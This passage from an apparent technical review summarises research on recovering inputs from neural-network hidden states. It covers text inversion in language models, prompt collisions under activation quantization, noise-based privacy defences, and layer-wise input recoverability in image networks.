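- Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a small network to translate a last-token hidden state into input for a second language model, which then writes out the text. Using 640,000 training examples, they recovered about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. Longer passages lost more of their exact wording but kept much of their meaning.
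- Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, counted a token as correct only if it was in the right position. For Qwen 3 0.6B, accuracy was 35.7% on 16-token texts, 12.7% on 64-token texts and 5.6% on 512-token texts.

Badger concludes that the hidden states of language models contain little information about their input. This does not contradict the theorem, because Badger's result concerns usable information rather than mutual information. Badger defines good memory as what a decoder can recover within a fixed computing budget, about 24 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and accepts that language models give each text in a finite set a different output.

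A comparison with other networks supports Badger's interpretation. On 512-token texts, decoders recovered about 5% of tokens from small networks trained to predict the next token, barely more than from untrained ones. The decoders recovered 34% or 77%, depending on the architecture, from networks trained to reproduce their input. A single vector can therefore store a long text in a readable form, but predicting the next token does not train a network to do so.

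### Margins and quantization

Noise can make two prompts impossible to tell apart. The margin of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between any two of their hidden states. Von Strauss proves that all the states remain distinct if noise moves each by less than half the margin. For example, two states that are 1 apart cannot meet unless at least one moves by 0.5 or more. SIPIT has a similar guarantee, but it depends only on the distances between the hidden states of possible next tokens after the same prefix.

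Von Strauss tested how close real models come to this limit by quantizing their activations, which means rounding each one to one of a few evenly spaced levels. If the largest activation in a layer is 100, 8-bit levels are about 0.8 apart and 4-bit levels are about 13 apart, so 4-bit quantization turns every activation between −6.7 and 6.7 into zero.

Rounding moves a hidden state of d units by at most √d times half the spacing, so it cannot cause collisions if the spacing is below the margin divided by √d. In Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, 8-bit rounding meets this condition if the layer's largest activation is below about twice the margin. For 4-bit rounding, the largest activation must be below about an eighth of the margin.

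In tests on up to 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers. The test used one range for a whole layer, so a single extreme activation could make the levels coarser for every unit. Using a separate range for each unit might avoid some of these collisions.

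Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they quantized the weights instead of the activations, even at 4 bits. The smallest distance between last-layer hidden states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations can still take many values, while storing a recording at 4 bits rounds the activations, which maps different recorded values to the same number.

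SIPIT also recovered all 50 test prompts from each of two models with 4-bit weights, which shows that inversion works on quantized models. But this result shows little about how well inversion tolerates noise if the same quantized model produced both the recorded states and the candidates.

An observer's copy of a model may use a different number format from the original. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares TinyLlama-1.1B in two 16-bit formats. The same prompts gave hidden states that differed by 0.002 at the first layer and 0.93 at the last, always less than 1.3% of their length. The observer has to accept matches within a tolerance of that size. That tolerance is of the same order of magnitude as the smallest last-layer distance in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models are not directly comparable.

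Random noise usually does less harm than the half-margin rule suggests. Noise makes the wrong one of two candidates look closer only if it pushes the hidden state more than halfway along the line between them. Random noise in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any one line. If the candidates are 1 apart, noise of length 10 moves the state by about 0.16 in that direction, well short of 0.5. But Fan and colleagues found that noise aimed in a harmful direction caused much larger reconstruction errors than random noise of the same size.

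### Noise as a privacy defence

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested whether adding noise to hidden states can protect a user's text. One experiment used 32-token texts and the middle layer of GPT-2 Small. For each type of noise, Bell trained a decoder on the noisy hidden states at every position:

| Noise | Texts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
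| Equal on every unit | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Larger on units that affect the output less | 0% | 1.1% |

Equal noise protected the text much less than the fall in exact recovery suggests. If each token independently has a 95.3% chance of being right, all 32 will be right about 21% of the time. The two noisy rows use the same scale factor but different total amounts of noise, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of where the noise is placed. A similar decoder given only the last token's noise-free hidden state recovered 7.8% of tokens and no texts exactly.

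Noise strong enough to protect the text also disrupted the model. Across five models, Bell tried 1,536 combinations of layer, noise type and noise level, looking for two properties:

- The model still chose its original top token at least half the time.
- An attacker who compared the noisy state with a large set of candidate texts picked the right one at most half the time.

No combination had both. Bell also trained a new type of transformer that separates the units used for prediction from the rest. It reached this middle ground, but its prediction loss was 5.8 to 6.1 nats per token, compared with 4.2 for an ordinary model of the same size.

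The measured protection also depended on what the attacker knew. In Mistral 7B, Bell concentrated the noise in 128 directions chosen to confuse an attacker who compares hidden states by ordinary distance. This attacker identified 7% of texts under that noise and 93% to 95% under other noise that disrupted the model equally. An attacker who knew which directions were noisy ignored them and identified every text. A claim that a recording tolerates a certain amount of noise should therefore state what the observer knows about the noise.

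### Recovering a layer's own input in image networks

Text is easier to recover exactly than images because the observer only has to pick the right token from a list, and an approximate match can identify it. An image has to be reconstructed number by number. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure recovery on a continuous scale. They also ask how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's immediate input from that layer's output.

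They studied convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same weights to many small patches of an image. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one random patch of a layer's input from each of 48,000 images. A patch of 3 × 3 positions with 128 values at each position contains 1,152 numbers.
2. Compute the layer's output for each patch.
3. On 40,000 of the patches, fit a linear decoder that predicts the patch from the output.
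4. On the other 8,000, calculate recoverability as R² = 1 − (average squared error)/(variance of the patches).

An observer who has recorded both the input and the output of a layer could do this without the weights.

In seven of the nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, recoverability was close to 1.0 at the first layer but only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last. These figures exclude layers that process only one position at a time. In MobileNetV2, recoverability fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer. This rise does not violate the data processing inequality, because each score compares a layer with its own input, not with the original image.

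Depth turned out to be a less consistent predictor than effective compression. To calculate effective compression, the researchers count how many independent directions account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, then divide by the number of outputs. A value of 5 means that the layer has to squeeze five directions into each output. Four layers of ResNet50 with the same 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs show the effect:

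| Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

Across the networks, the rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. Depth predicted recoverability well in networks that repeat one type of layer, such as VGG16 (−0.97), but not in ResNet50 (−0.28) or MobileNetV2 (−0.18), which alternate between layer types.

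Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones while keeping its input patches the same. Across 13 networks, including four trained on smaller images, the average difference in recoverability between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. In ten of them, trained weights made the input slightly less recoverable. Most of the fall with depth therefore comes from the layers' shapes and the patches they receive, rather than each layer's own trained weights.

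Like the reconstruction entropy described earlier, the scores depend on the decoder. In layers that compress their input, larger decoders kept recovering more, and the decoders failed two quality checks that the researchers had set in advance. The linear decoder's scores are therefore lower limits on how much of the input can be recovered. The comparison with random weights is more reliable, since it had the same sign with the linear decoder as with the largest one in 18 of 20 cases.

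### Why R² is not information in bits

R² measures the share of variance that a decoder recovers, so it gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most. Mutual information depends on how precisely the output determines the input along each direction, even those with little variance. The two measures can therefore rank layers in opposite orders.

Suppose a layer's input consists of two independent Gaussian variables, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. Layer A passes on the first with noise of variance 1 and drops the second. Layer B passes on the first with noise of variance 10 and the second with noise of variance 0.01.

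| | R² of the best decoder | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.98 | 3.3 bits |
| Layer B | 0.91 | 5.1 bits |

Layer A has the higher R² because it preserves the large variable better, but layer B preserves more information.

Spiridonov and colleagues found the same conflict in Gaussian models based on four layers of ResNet18, for which they could calculate both quantities exactly. In one layer with very little noise, the mutual information between the patch and the output was 206 bits with trained weights and 261 bits with random weights. In two deeper layers, trained weights also preserved less information, but at low noise they gave a higher R². The two measures gave different rankings of trained and random weights in six of 16 comparisons.

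They also tested small black-and-white patches, which have at most 512 possible patterns. A noiseless layer with continuous outputs usually gives each pattern its own output, so the output determines the patch, even if a linear decoder reconstructs it badly. After they added noise, the rank correlation between R² and the share of information retained was 0.97 for the best possible decoder and 0.85 for a linear one.
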